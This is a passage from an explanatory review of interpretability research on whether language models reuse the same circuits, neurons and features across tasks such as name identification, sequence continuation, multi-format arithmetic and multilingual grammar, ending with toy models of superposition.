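The change caused no new mistakes. It also didn't make the model better at working out the answer, since the researchers had to tell it which colours were wrong. The gain from the negative mover head alone is not very surprising, because that head makes anything it attends to less likely.

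In the name task, inhibition heads work by diverting the mover heads' attention. After the repair, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

The repair is stronger evidence of a shared subskill than the overlap of 0.78, which could be just as high if the shared heads held different features for each task. The researchers used the name circuit to correctly predict how changing one group of heads would affect another in a task with different words and grammar. The change also nearly doubled the model's accuracy, which very few crude interventions would do, though many make a model worse. The experiment supports a shared subskill of suppressing some candidates and copying what is left. GPT-2 Medium fails to direct the suppression properly when the candidates are colours.

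The 78% figure is less secure than the repair result because it depends on the cutoff and comes from one fairly small model. Merullo and colleagues chose 2% as the smallest threshold that captured the heads they had identified for both tasks. In a preliminary look at larger versions of GPT-2, they compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's answer. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. The top heads in GPT-2 XL still had similar functions, since five of the ten for the name task also acted as mover heads or negative mover heads on coloured objects.

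Two further tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared much less with the name task:

- **Greater-than.** The model must complete a sentence about a war that began in 1732 with a later year. Only 3 of the circuit's 18 components were also in the name circuit, and all three were induction heads. MLP blocks did most of the work of comparing the numbers.
- **Capital cities.** The model must name a country's capital. Four of the circuit's 16 components were also in both the name and coloured-objects circuits. All four were mover heads, which here copied the capital out of the model's representation of the country.

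Two tasks therefore do not necessarily overlap as much as the names and coloured objects tasks did, although later automated comparisons found that unrelated tasks can also share many components. In these four tasks, the shared components were mostly the ones you would expect if the model reuses a subskill wherever a task needs it.

Other researchers have tested sharing by ablating heads found on one task and measuring how performance on another changes. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M strings of repeated symbols and found eight heads that made its preference between "yes" and "no" depend on how many of each symbol there were. They then gave it sixteen short reports, such as that an item was open or was not closed, and asked which state had more support. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage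 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The heads evidently contribute to both tasks, but they may do different things in each.

### One task can have several mechanisms

Comparing one circuit per task assumes that the model handles every example of a task in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by writing 32 variants of four tasks. Some variants of the name task used three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. In the entity binding task, the model reads which object is in which box and must then say what a particular box contains. The other two tasks were addition and continuing repeated sequences.

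They used EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each variant, keeping the top 5% of edges, in GPT-2 small and in Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then ran each circuit on other variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it performed worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the measurement noise.

| Task | Pairs where both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
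|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In only 43 of the 136 pairs was each circuit faithful to the other variant. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence that a single task can have different mechanisms. One-way transfer is more ambiguous, because one variant might need everything the other needs plus something extra. Some of the failures may also be small, since any shortfall larger than the noise counted as a failure, but others were large. In Qwen, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

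Overlap between circuits was a poor guide to whether they would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer. Repeated sequences transferred every time, which fits the earlier finding that quite different copying circuits in Pythia rely on the same core.

A circuit can also combine two mechanisms without this showing in its faithfulness score. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit in Llama. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition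 circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

Strictly, the overlap that Merullo and colleagues measured applies only to the kinds of prompts they used. A name task with three people might share more or fewer heads with the coloured-objects task. To remove an ability, a developer might have to find several mechanisms, and a circuit found with one style of prompt might not include all of them.

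### Digits, number words and months

The name and coloured-objects tasks look different but share some steps. The tasks in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2024) are much more alike: the model continues a sequence of numerals, number words or months. "3", "three" and "March" each come third in their sequence, so the model could process them all with the same computation. In a typical prompt for GPT-2 small, one person is born in February, another in March and another in April, and the model must supply the month for the next person. The prompts for numerals and number words used the same sentences.

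Lan and colleagues removed components one at a time, and kept a component only if removing it brought the circuit's performance below 80% of the intact model's. They measured performance by how much higher the model scored the next member of the sequence than the last one in the prompt. Heads are numbered by layer and then by position, so head 4.4 is head 4 in layer 4. The circuits for the three tasks shared several components, which they believe work as follows.

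1. Head 4.4 connects neighbouring members of a sequence. When the researchers shuffled the numerals in a prompt but left the months in order, it connected the months and ignored the numerals.
2. Head 7.11 passes this information to the end of the prompt, giving more weight to recent members.
3. Head 9.1 attends almost entirely to the last member and raises the probability of what comes next.
4. The MLP block in layer 9 does most of the work of getting from the last member to the next.

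Evidence for the last step comes from converting the model's internal activity into a prediction after each layer. In more than 90% of prompts for each task, the prediction changed from the last member of the sequence just before this block to the next member just after it. Ablating the block in the intact model reduced performance by 71% to 84%, depending on the task.

Removing head 4.4, 7.11 or 9.1 from a circuit reduced performance by between 28% and 73% on every task. Removing head 0.1 had an even larger effect, but that head responds to any repeated pattern, including the repeated sentence structure of the prompts, so it is probably a general-purpose component. In the intact model, the heads' importance varied by task. Ablating head 9.1 there reduced performance by 44% on months, 30% on number words and only 9% on numerals, perhaps because the model has backups for numerals, which are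 a more common kind of sequence.

Lan and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks, replacing the activity of every component outside the circuit with its activity on corrupted prompts. As a control, they did the same with the circuit for the name task.

| Circuit left intact | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
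| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Names | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The figures are percentages of the intact model's performance. A negative figure means the model was more likely to repeat the last member than to continue the sequence. The name circuit contains every MLP block and 26 attention heads, including head 0.1, so its failure shows that those parts are not enough to continue a sequence. The sharing among the three sequence circuits must depend on something more specific.

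The sharing is also incomplete. The number-words circuit works for all three tasks and contains nearly all of the numerals circuit, but the months circuit recovers less than half of the performance on numerals and number words. Months may need only some of the components that numbers need, perhaps because little besides "May" can follow "April" in a list of months, whereas many numbers can plausibly follow a 4.

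### What else breaks in Llama-2

GPT-2 small is too weak at arithmetic to show whether removing these circuits would also damage arithmetic, so Lan and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They found a circuit for each of the three sequences, usually containing 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. They zeroed all the heads in each circuit and counted how many of 50 prompts the model then got wrong, using only prompts that need numbers or order. For comparison, they zeroed 100 random heads, excluding the 16 that all three circuits share.

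| Task | Wrong after ablating a sequence circuit | Wrong after ablating 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Counting up in twos | 96–100% | 8% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 98–100% | 33% |
| Subtracting two-digit numbers | 92–96% | 20% |
| Adding one-digit numbers | 46–92% | 16% |

Each range covers the three sequence circuits. Ablating even the months circuit completely destroyed two-digit addition. This would make sense if continuing a sequence is a form of adding one. But the ablations were not tested on a task such as grammar or factual recall, so they can't show whether the circuits share a number subskill or contain general machinery that the model needs for almost any answer. Zero ablation itself may also have caused some of the damage.

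Lan and colleagues got more specific evidence by ablating fewer heads. They removed only the three that mattered most for all three sequences, then tested the model on questions about dates. On questions such as which month comes nine months after August, the model got 37% of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 13% after ablating three random heads. On questions asking for the date some days ahead, it got 24% wrong, compared with 9%. The errors were often small. For the date 26 days after August 19th, the ablated model answered September 12th instead of September 14th. A model that had lost its general abilities would probably not come so close.

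### Heads that advance any ordered sequence

One of the three heads in Llama-2, like head 9.1 in GPT-2 small, belongs to a type that Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". To find such heads, Gould and colleagues passed a word through the model's first MLP block and then directly through one head's output weights, without involving any other part of the model. They repeated this for the members of eight kinds of sequence, including numbers up to 200, days, months and letters:

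successor score = share of members for which the head favours the next member over every other member of the same sequence

A head counts as a successor head if it scores above one half. Such heads are rare within a model. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head scored eight times as high as the next best. It also supported the right answer more than any other head did in all 64 numbered lists that Gould and colleagues took from ordinary text.

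To see whether the head does the same computation for every sequence, the researchers examined its input by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activity down into a few features at a time. They found ten features that correspond to the final digit of a number. The feature for 2 is active for "2", "32" and "172", but also for "second", "twelve" and "February". Swapping these features could change a word's position in its sequence. When the researchers subtracted the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head's output favoured "eighth".

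This worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months, as long as the new digit was larger than the old one. It worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, because the head is biased towards larger numbers for reasons the ten features don't capture. The same edits did not work at all for days or letters. The head advances all of these sequences, so the model must represent the position of a day or letter at least partly through other features. Deleting the whole head should therefore weaken the model's ability to continue all of these sequences, while deleting only the ten features might leave days and letters largely intact.

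The head also has functions unrelated to order. In 128 passages of ordinary text, continuing a sequence accounted for 38% of the head's total benefit to the model's predictions. Other benefits came from copying earlier words, choosing a later but not adjacent member of a sequence, and forming acronyms, such as beginning "MTM" after "Microsoft Test Manager". A single head can thus hold both a subskill that several tasks share and an unrelated one, so removing this head would probably harm the model's ability to form acronyms as well as its ability to continue a sequence of weekdays.

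Successor heads may also produce different kinds of output in different tasks. Head 9.1 in GPT-2 small usually turned a numeral or number word into the next one. But when Lan and colleagues gave it "August", its top outputs were forms of "eighth" and "ninth", not "September". The head seems to supply a position in the order, which later parts of the model, perhaps including the layer-9 MLP block, would then have to turn into a month. If so, the months task shares the step of counting forward with the number tasks but needs an extra step to produce the answer.

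### Similar circles, different neurons

Tasks may share features without sharing circuits. Language models often represent a repeating sequence, such as the days of the week, as points around a circle, so "two days later" is a movement around that circle. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) asked whether the neurons that produce this movement in one task could also produce it in another. They used nine repeating sequences, including weekdays, months, musical notes and clock positions, and asked for the item one or two steps forward or back. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered accurately enough on seven of the nine sequences, and represented those seven in a circular arrangement that also appeared with new prompts.

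For each of the seven, they searched one layer for a small set of MLP neurons that could preserve at least 80% of that layer's MLP contribution to the answer. The sets had little in common, with a median Jaccard index of 0.122. Desai and Pendharkar then transplanted activity from one task to another. With weekdays as the source and months as the target, the test goes like this:

1. Run a months prompt, but set the neurons of the weekday circuit to zero at the last token.
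2. Measure how much the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer shrinks.
3. Run the prompt again, this time filling those neurons with activity from a weekday prompt that has the same shift and starts at the corresponding point on the circle.
4. Calculate how much of the lost lead comes back.

restoration = (lead after filling − lead after zeroing) / (normal lead − lead after zeroing)

One control used activity from the opposite side of the circle, another used activity from a weekday prompt with a different shift, and a third used a random set of neurons of the same size. Across 42 source-target pairs, the matching activity restored 0.252 more of the lead than the average of the three controls (95% confidence interval 0.162 to 0.349).

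Most of that advantage came from a single control. Matching activity restored 0.651 more than activity with the wrong shift, which implies that it beat the average of the other two controls by only about 0.05. The size and direction of the shift mattered much more than the starting point. Activity that encodes "one step forward" in weekdays can evidently replace the equivalent activity in months, but a circular representation in both tasks is not enough by itself, because activity from the same weekday circle with a different shift does not work. Desai and Pendharkar also scored how similarly two circuits moved points around their circles, and this score had almost no correlation with how well the transplant worked (0.031).

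The experiment is good evidence that tasks can encode a shift in compatible ways even when the circuits found for them share few neurons, but weaker evidence that the tasks use separate neurons. The test counts only prompts where zeroing the source circuit affects the target task. On those prompts, the months task must depend on weekday neurons, most of which are not in the months circuit. Only three of the seven circuits still reached the 80% mark on new prompts, which also suggests that the search missed important neurons. An overlap of 0.122 could therefore make deleting the weekday neurons seem safer for the months task than it is.

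## The same problem in digits, words, code and other languages

Weekdays and months are different sequences, so a model could have learned them separately. A stricter test of sharing keeps the problem the same and changes only its form, as in "2 + 5", "two plus five" and the Italian "due più cinque". A language model might solve these with one mechanism or several. If it uses several, removing the one for digits could leave it able to add numbers written as words.

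### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced features through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP blocks using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they traced how these features influenced each other on the way to the answer, then changed some of them in the original model to test whether the model responded as expected.

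For "36+59=", the features form two routes that run in parallel and then meet:

1. On the first route, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That in turn feeds a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the second route, a feature for a number ending in 9 feeds one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. That feeds a feature for a sum ending in 5.
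3. The model combines the two results. A sum near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The middle feature on the second route, which the researchers label "\_6 + \_9", works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Nothing in this circuit corresponds to carrying a one. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the one. So a model's own account isn't reliable evidence of whether it uses the same method for two forms of a problem.

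### Sums that don't look like sums

The "\_6 + \_9" feature is also active in ordinary text, in places where the next number happens to depend on such a sum:

- A table of astronomical measurements, where one period began at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicts that this one ended at minute 45.
- A cost column that has reached $26,880 and rises by about $9,000 a row.
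- A citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year comes next. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

In the citation, five features from the plain addition circuits combine with others that represent when the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "\_6 + \_9" feature with the one for "\_9 + \_9", the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

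The researchers changed one narrow piece of the model's arithmetic on a text with no plus sign, and the model made the error expected from that change. Unrelated features stored in the same neurons would not produce that error, so the arithmetic is a shared subskill in the strict sense.

The model can also use the same sum in different ways. In "(4 + 5) \* 3", the features for 4 + 5 make "9" a more likely output, as they would in a plain sum. Because the expression continues, they also feed into later features that multiply the 9 by 3, and the model outputs 27.

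These are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a fraction of what the model does. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why attention heads attend to what they do. It is still unknown how the model detects that a journal citation requires addition.

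Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested reuse more systematically in Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model. They gave it ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, such as which month comes six months after August. The model seems to turn August into 8, add 6 to get 14, and turn 14 into February, even though it arranges months in a circle and could in principle move six places around it.

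The main evidence comes from patching between tasks. In all four tasks, the model combines the two inputs at the MLP block in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found the few directions in the residual stream that carry the result in each task, then copied the activity along those directions from one kind of prompt to another.

- **From sums to months.** Activity from "6+8=" should make a months prompt produce "February". This kind of patch worked about as often as the model answers months questions correctly in the first place. On weekdays and hours it worked at least 40% of the time.
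- **From months to sums.** Activity from "six months after August" should make an unrelated sum come out as 14. The model gave the expected number more than 60% of the time, if answers exactly 100 too high also count, and it never gave a month.

The second patch also shows that the model had not yet converted the sum to a month at layer 18. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers after patching. Some wrong answers arise only in the conversion. On months questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time.

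The addition itself appears to depend on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, and they are the same 28 in all four tasks. Some track whether the sum is odd or even, and others track its remainder after division by a larger number such as 5 or 10. Like the heads in Gemma-2 that apply "+1" to both numbers and letters, these neurons perform the same operation in several tasks. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the company where much of the work took place, describes this account as incomplete because changing the answer through these remainders alone required about ten times their natural strength.

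### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three circuits have much the same structure, with separate groups of features for the request for an opposite, for smallness and for the language. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three final circuits.

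They tested each group by swapping it for another:

- Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, made the model give a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. The swap only worked at about four times the features' natural strength.
- Replacing smallness with heat, again from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in each language.
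- Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

The first two results are good evidence that the features serve the same function in each language, because the replacements came from English and still worked in French and Chinese. But the shared features connect more directly to English words than to words in other languages, which makes English something like the default output.

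To see how far this extends, the researchers had paragraphs on many subjects translated. For each layer, they computed the Jaccard overlap between the features active on a paragraph and those active on its translation, and compared it with the overlap for unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared much more across languages.

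Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The gap between the models was especially large for features shared between Chinese and the two European languages. If sharing does increase with size, what a large model learns in one language should help it more in others, which would be one reason for its abilities to rise together. But comparing two models can't separate the effect of size from the effects of their other differences. The overlap also counts every active feature, whether or not the model needs it for a task.

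### When two languages need different grammar

If a model shares parts between two languages because both need the same subskill, the sharing should stop where they need different subskills. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with English and Chinese.

The researchers began with the name task, which has the same structure in English and Chinese. In BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, they recorded how often each attention head contributed substantially. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions. The correlation between the English name task and an unrelated English task about past tenses was 0.48, which serves as a baseline because some heads are active on almost any task. Using patching, the researchers then found the familiar stages of the name circuit in both languages, mostly carried out by the same heads.

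Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-2 small with a model of the same architecture trained only on Chinese. The two had learned nearly the same sequence of steps, although GPT-2 had negative mover heads and the Chinese model had a different kind of head for suppressing the repeated name. Because separate networks can't share heads, similar algorithms in two languages don't show that one model uses the same parts for both. Testing that required the comparison inside BLOOM.

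The past-tense task is where the languages differ. "Walk" becomes "walked" in English, while the Chinese verb keeps its form. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, three heads that copy the verb from earlier in the prompt mattered in both languages. Zeroing them pushed the correct verb down the model's ranking of next tokens by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese. Zeroing the last few MLP blocks had a very different effect:

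| Qwen on the past-tense task | Intact | Last MLP blocks zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| English: prefers the past form to the present | 97% | 47% |
| English: correct verb is the top prediction | 58% | 18% |
| Chinese: correct verb is the top prediction | 25% | 24% |

The ablation removed the model's ability to form the English past tense but spared the Chinese equivalent, so selective removal worked here on a very small scale. However, the intact model scored low in Chinese, which left its score less room to fall. The table also covers only one task in each language, so the same blocks may do much more than form past tenses.

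*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to 29 languages and five model families. The verb changes with its subject in 24 of the languages. It stays the same in four others, at least in the forms tested, and in English it changes only for "she", "he" or "it". The researchers patched one attention head at a time, measured how far each patch moved the model towards the right verb ending, and compared the resulting maps of important heads between languages.

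The maps for languages that mark agreement resembled each other much more than they resembled the maps for languages that don't. English was in between, but it moved closer to the first group when the verb needed an "-s", as in "she walks". A model therefore seems to use the shared heads when a sentence requires agreement, whatever the language. When the same head was important in two languages, it also divided its attention similarly between the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt, with an average similarity of 0.93. This comparison is fairly coarse because it uses only three categories, and the prompts were more like grammar drills than ordinary sentences.

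*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that changes to internal activity that were trained to alter the grammar of one language also worked in other languages, significantly better than controls.

### Digits and number words

Models are much better at arithmetic in some forms than in others, so it is a good place to look for the effects of partial sharing. Kisako and colleagues compared calculating "2 \* 1 + 3", calculating "two times one plus three", and spelling out the first expression in words. In five models, the two calculations had similar circuits, but spelling out had a different one, even though it had the same input as the first calculation. The circuit depended mainly on what the model had to do with the expression. Arithmetic circuits were also largely separate from those for grammar.

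Those circuits consist of connections between whole heads and MLP blocks. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, compared neurons, and found much less in common between the forms. They tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems. Each problem added or subtracted two or three numbers of two or three digits, and appeared in digits, English, Spanish and Italian. They found the neurons for each form as follows:

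1. Take a problem such as "44 + 22 =" and flip its sign to get "44 − 22 =".
2. Record the model's own answer to each, right or wrong.
3. Measure how strongly the model prefers the first answer to the second, as log P(first answer) − log P(second answer). Rescale this so that it is 1 on the original problem and 0 on the flipped one.
4. Use attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron, at the last token of the prompt, contributes to that preference.
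5. Average the scores over all the problems and keep the top 1% of neurons.

The second step is unusual because most circuit searches look for the parts that favour the correct answer. The models were usually wrong in Italian, so such a search would have looked for a circuit they were not using.

| Form | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
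|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The overlaps are small but far above the 0.005 expected by chance. An overlap of 0.145 means that the English and digit circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, and an overlap of 0.069 means that about an eighth are shared. Most of the important neurons still differ from one form to another, even in English.

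Models are more accurate on the forms that share more with the digit circuit. Models with greater overlap also tend to be more accurate in English and Spanish. However, the correlations across models are based on only 13 models, and better training could raise both accuracy and overlap without one causing the other.

Comparing problems within a single model avoids that difficulty. For each verbal problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the digit circuit's neurons and called the total the loading. Problems the model solved had higher loadings. In English, this correlation was significant in 12 of the 13 models, with a median of 0.38. It was significant in 11 models in Spanish and 9 in Italian.

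When the loading was low, meaning the model made little use of its digit circuit, accuracy was close to zero. Accuracy rose with the loading, but so did the uncertainty about whether a given answer would be right. This makes sense if the digit circuit handles only part of the task. The model must also read the number words correctly and express the result, and an error in either step would make the answer wrong even if the circuit added correctly. A developer could therefore use low loading to predict failure with some confidence, but couldn't rely on high loading to predict success.

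The researchers repeated the test with exact patching. They ran the flipped problem, overwrote the digit circuit's neurons with their activity on the original problem, and measured how much of the original preference came back. More came back on problems the model could solve. This correlation was positive in 35 of the 38 combinations of model and verbal form, and significant in 32. It was much stronger than for random neurons from the same layers.

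They also checked, in Llama-3.1-8B, whether there is anything special about digits:

- When they balanced the problems so that each form had the same accuracy, the circuit for any form predicted success in every other form, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53.
- A digit circuit built only from problems that the model got wrong predicted almost nothing in the other forms. That circuit came from 400 problems rather than 1,600, so some of the difference could be noise.

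What matters, apparently, is having a reference circuit that works. Digits are convenient because models usually get them right.

In the same model, the uncertainty of the next-token prediction explained about as much of the variation as the loading did in English (11.9% against 11.0%) and nearly four times as much in Spanish. The loading did at least as well as two probes, small classifiers that the researchers trained on digit problems to predict whether the model would be right.

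De Varda and colleagues acknowledge a bigger limitation, which is that they can measure whether two forms engage the same neurons but can't tell what procedure those neurons carry out. For example, their method can't distinguish a shared adding step from shared neurons that represent the size of a number. They also acknowledge that they have no theory of why overlap should predict success or when it should stop doing so.

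### A small core for symbols, code and word problems

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked more closely at what the shared neurons do. They gave three Llama-3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as symbolic sums, Python code and word problems. The calculations covered all four basic operations, and each answer was a single number token. In the 8-billion-parameter model, layer 19 was the earliest layer where a simple classifier could read the answer from the model's activity, whichever form the problem took, so the researchers concentrated on the later layers.

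They ranked the neurons in each layer separately for each form, using attribution patching to choose 2,000 candidates and exact patching to order them. Then they compared the top of the three lists. The overlap was greatest at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, less than 1% of the total, and declined as the lists got longer. Longer random lists would overlap more, so the decline suggests that the forms share a small core of neurons and that those ranked below it matter mainly for one form.

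Mean ablation of the core sharply reduced the model's support for the correct answer in all three forms, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. The reverse test ablated every neuron in the later MLP blocks except the shared ones. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer restored nearly all performance, while multiplication and division recovered more gradually. But the attention heads and earlier layers were left intact, so the core is enough only for the last part of the calculation.

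These ablation experiments tested only arithmetic, so they can't show whether removing the core would spare the model's other abilities. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which ablating arithmetic neurons left many other abilities comparatively unharmed.

The researchers then took calculations that the 8-billion-parameter model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the core's activity at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction failures when the failed problem was symbolic, and 80–85% of multiplication failures. Results for division were less consistent. Copying random neurons corrected almost no failures.

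Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures in one form come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from a separate circuit. Their result supports a slightly weaker claim, that the later layers use the patched neurons in the same way in both forms. It doesn't show where the failed calculation went wrong. By this point in a successful run, the neurons may already contain the answer, so the patch could simply be supplying it, and the error might be in an earlier step, such as getting the right numbers to the final token.

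To check whether the shared neurons have the same role in symbols, code and word problems, the researchers labelled each neuron by the patterns it responds to, such as results in a certain range or with a certain remainder. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of labels in all three forms. Agreement was much higher when partial matches were counted, with an average Jaccard index of 0.75 between pairs of forms. Most of the shared neurons therefore seem to have similar but not identical roles across the three forms.

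This is much more sharing than de Varda and colleagues found, but the two experiments differ in ways that favour this result. Naganna and colleagues looked for neurons using only problems that the model had solved, and the answers were always numerals. In de Varda and colleagues' experiment, the numbers were spelled out in words, sometimes in Italian, and the model usually gave the wrong answer. If a model fails partly because it doesn't use the shared circuit, leaving out its failures will make the sharing look more complete.

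### Learning longer sums from a related task

All of these comparisons start with a finished model. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead studied whether training on one task can extend a model's ability at another. They trained small transformers, with six layers of six heads, to add numbers of up to 16 digits. Models trained only on addition failed on longer sums, but those that also learned to subtract numbers of up to 32 digits could often add numbers of up to about 32 digits.

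The improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced subtraction with a control task in the same format that only required copying the first number, so seeing longer inputs was not enough. They found similar transfer between related tasks with strings of letters and between two ways of finding a path through a maze. For addition, transfer was strongest when the training lengths of the two tasks were within a factor of two of each other.

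To see whether the tasks shared heads, Cai and colleagues applied mean ablation to each head in turn and recorded how much accuracy each task lost. This gave each task a map of 36 numbers, one per head. At successive points in training, they compared the similarity of the two tasks' maps with the generalisation gap, the average difference in accuracy between the tasks across a range of lengths. For addition and subtraction, the gap was small when the maps were similar and large when they were not. The copying control showed no such relationship.

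| Measure of sharing | Follows the gap in arithmetic? | Follows the gap in string tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks depend on the same heads | Yes | Yes |
| Heads attend to the same positions | Yes | No |

This fits the idea that two abilities can improve together because they use the same parts. But the evidence is a correlation across training, and the researchers did not force the tasks to use separate heads to see whether the transfer would stop. Transfer also appeared with only some random starting weights, and accuracy on the longer sums fluctuated widely within a single training run.

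Training on ordinary text seems to help too. Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter language model, from different stages of its original training and trained each one further on short sums or small mazes. The later the version, the better it did on longer sums and larger mazes, even though the maze tokens were new to it. The researchers measured head sharing only in the small transformers, so it is not known whether SmolLM reused heads it had developed for text.

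## Superposition: different features in the same neurons and heads

The neurons shared by digits, code and word problems do similar work in all three, but two tasks can also share a component without sharing a subskill. A successor head, for example, advances ordered sequences and also helps to form acronyms.

Superposition, or storing more features than there are dimensions, is the leading explanation for why a model would use the same neurons or heads for unrelated functions. Features that share neurons still have their own directions, so removing one feature's direction might spare the others and be more precise than removing whole neurons or heads. How well this works depends on the angles between the directions.

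### A model small enough to see every feature

For *Toy Models of Superposition*, researchers at Anthropic built a network in which they could see exactly where each feature went. The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is usually absent, with a strength of zero. When present, its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The model has only m dimensions, fewer than n, and works in two steps:

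1. It compresses the input to h = Wx. Each column of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i.
2. It rebuilds the input as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), which equals ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b is a list of constants, one per output, that the model learns along with W. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with errors on more important features counting more.

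WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of feature directions. Before b and ReLU come in, the output for feature i is:

reading of feature i = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ) xᵢ + the sum of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ over all other features j

The first term is the correct signal. The sum is interference from the other active features, which add to or subtract from the reading. Interference is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but m dimensions have room for only m perpendicular directions, so a model with more than m features must either drop some or have interference.

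Without the ReLU, the model always kept the m most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were often active, but as the researchers made features rarer, it began to store more of them than it had dimensions.

Rarity matters because two features interfere only when at least one is active, and the interference does the most harm when both are. The ReLU also removes negative interference without adding error, and a slightly negative bias b removes small positive interference. In the simplest case, two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, W = [1, −1]. The model recovers either feature correctly when it occurs alone, but if both occur at equal strength, they cancel out and the model recovers neither.

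*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model with equally important features and describes an intermediate state in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some.

### Five features in two dimensions

When the Anthropic researchers gave the model two dimensions to represent five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the features' directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and non-neighbouring ones are 144° apart.

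Suppose every direction has length 1, b is zero, and only feature 1 is active, at full strength. Its reading is 1. Features 2 and 5, its neighbours, get false readings of cos 72°, or 0.31. Features 3 and 4 get cos 144°, or −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. In the trained model, a negative b also removes the 0.31, and slightly longer directions make up for what b subtracts from feature 1's reading.

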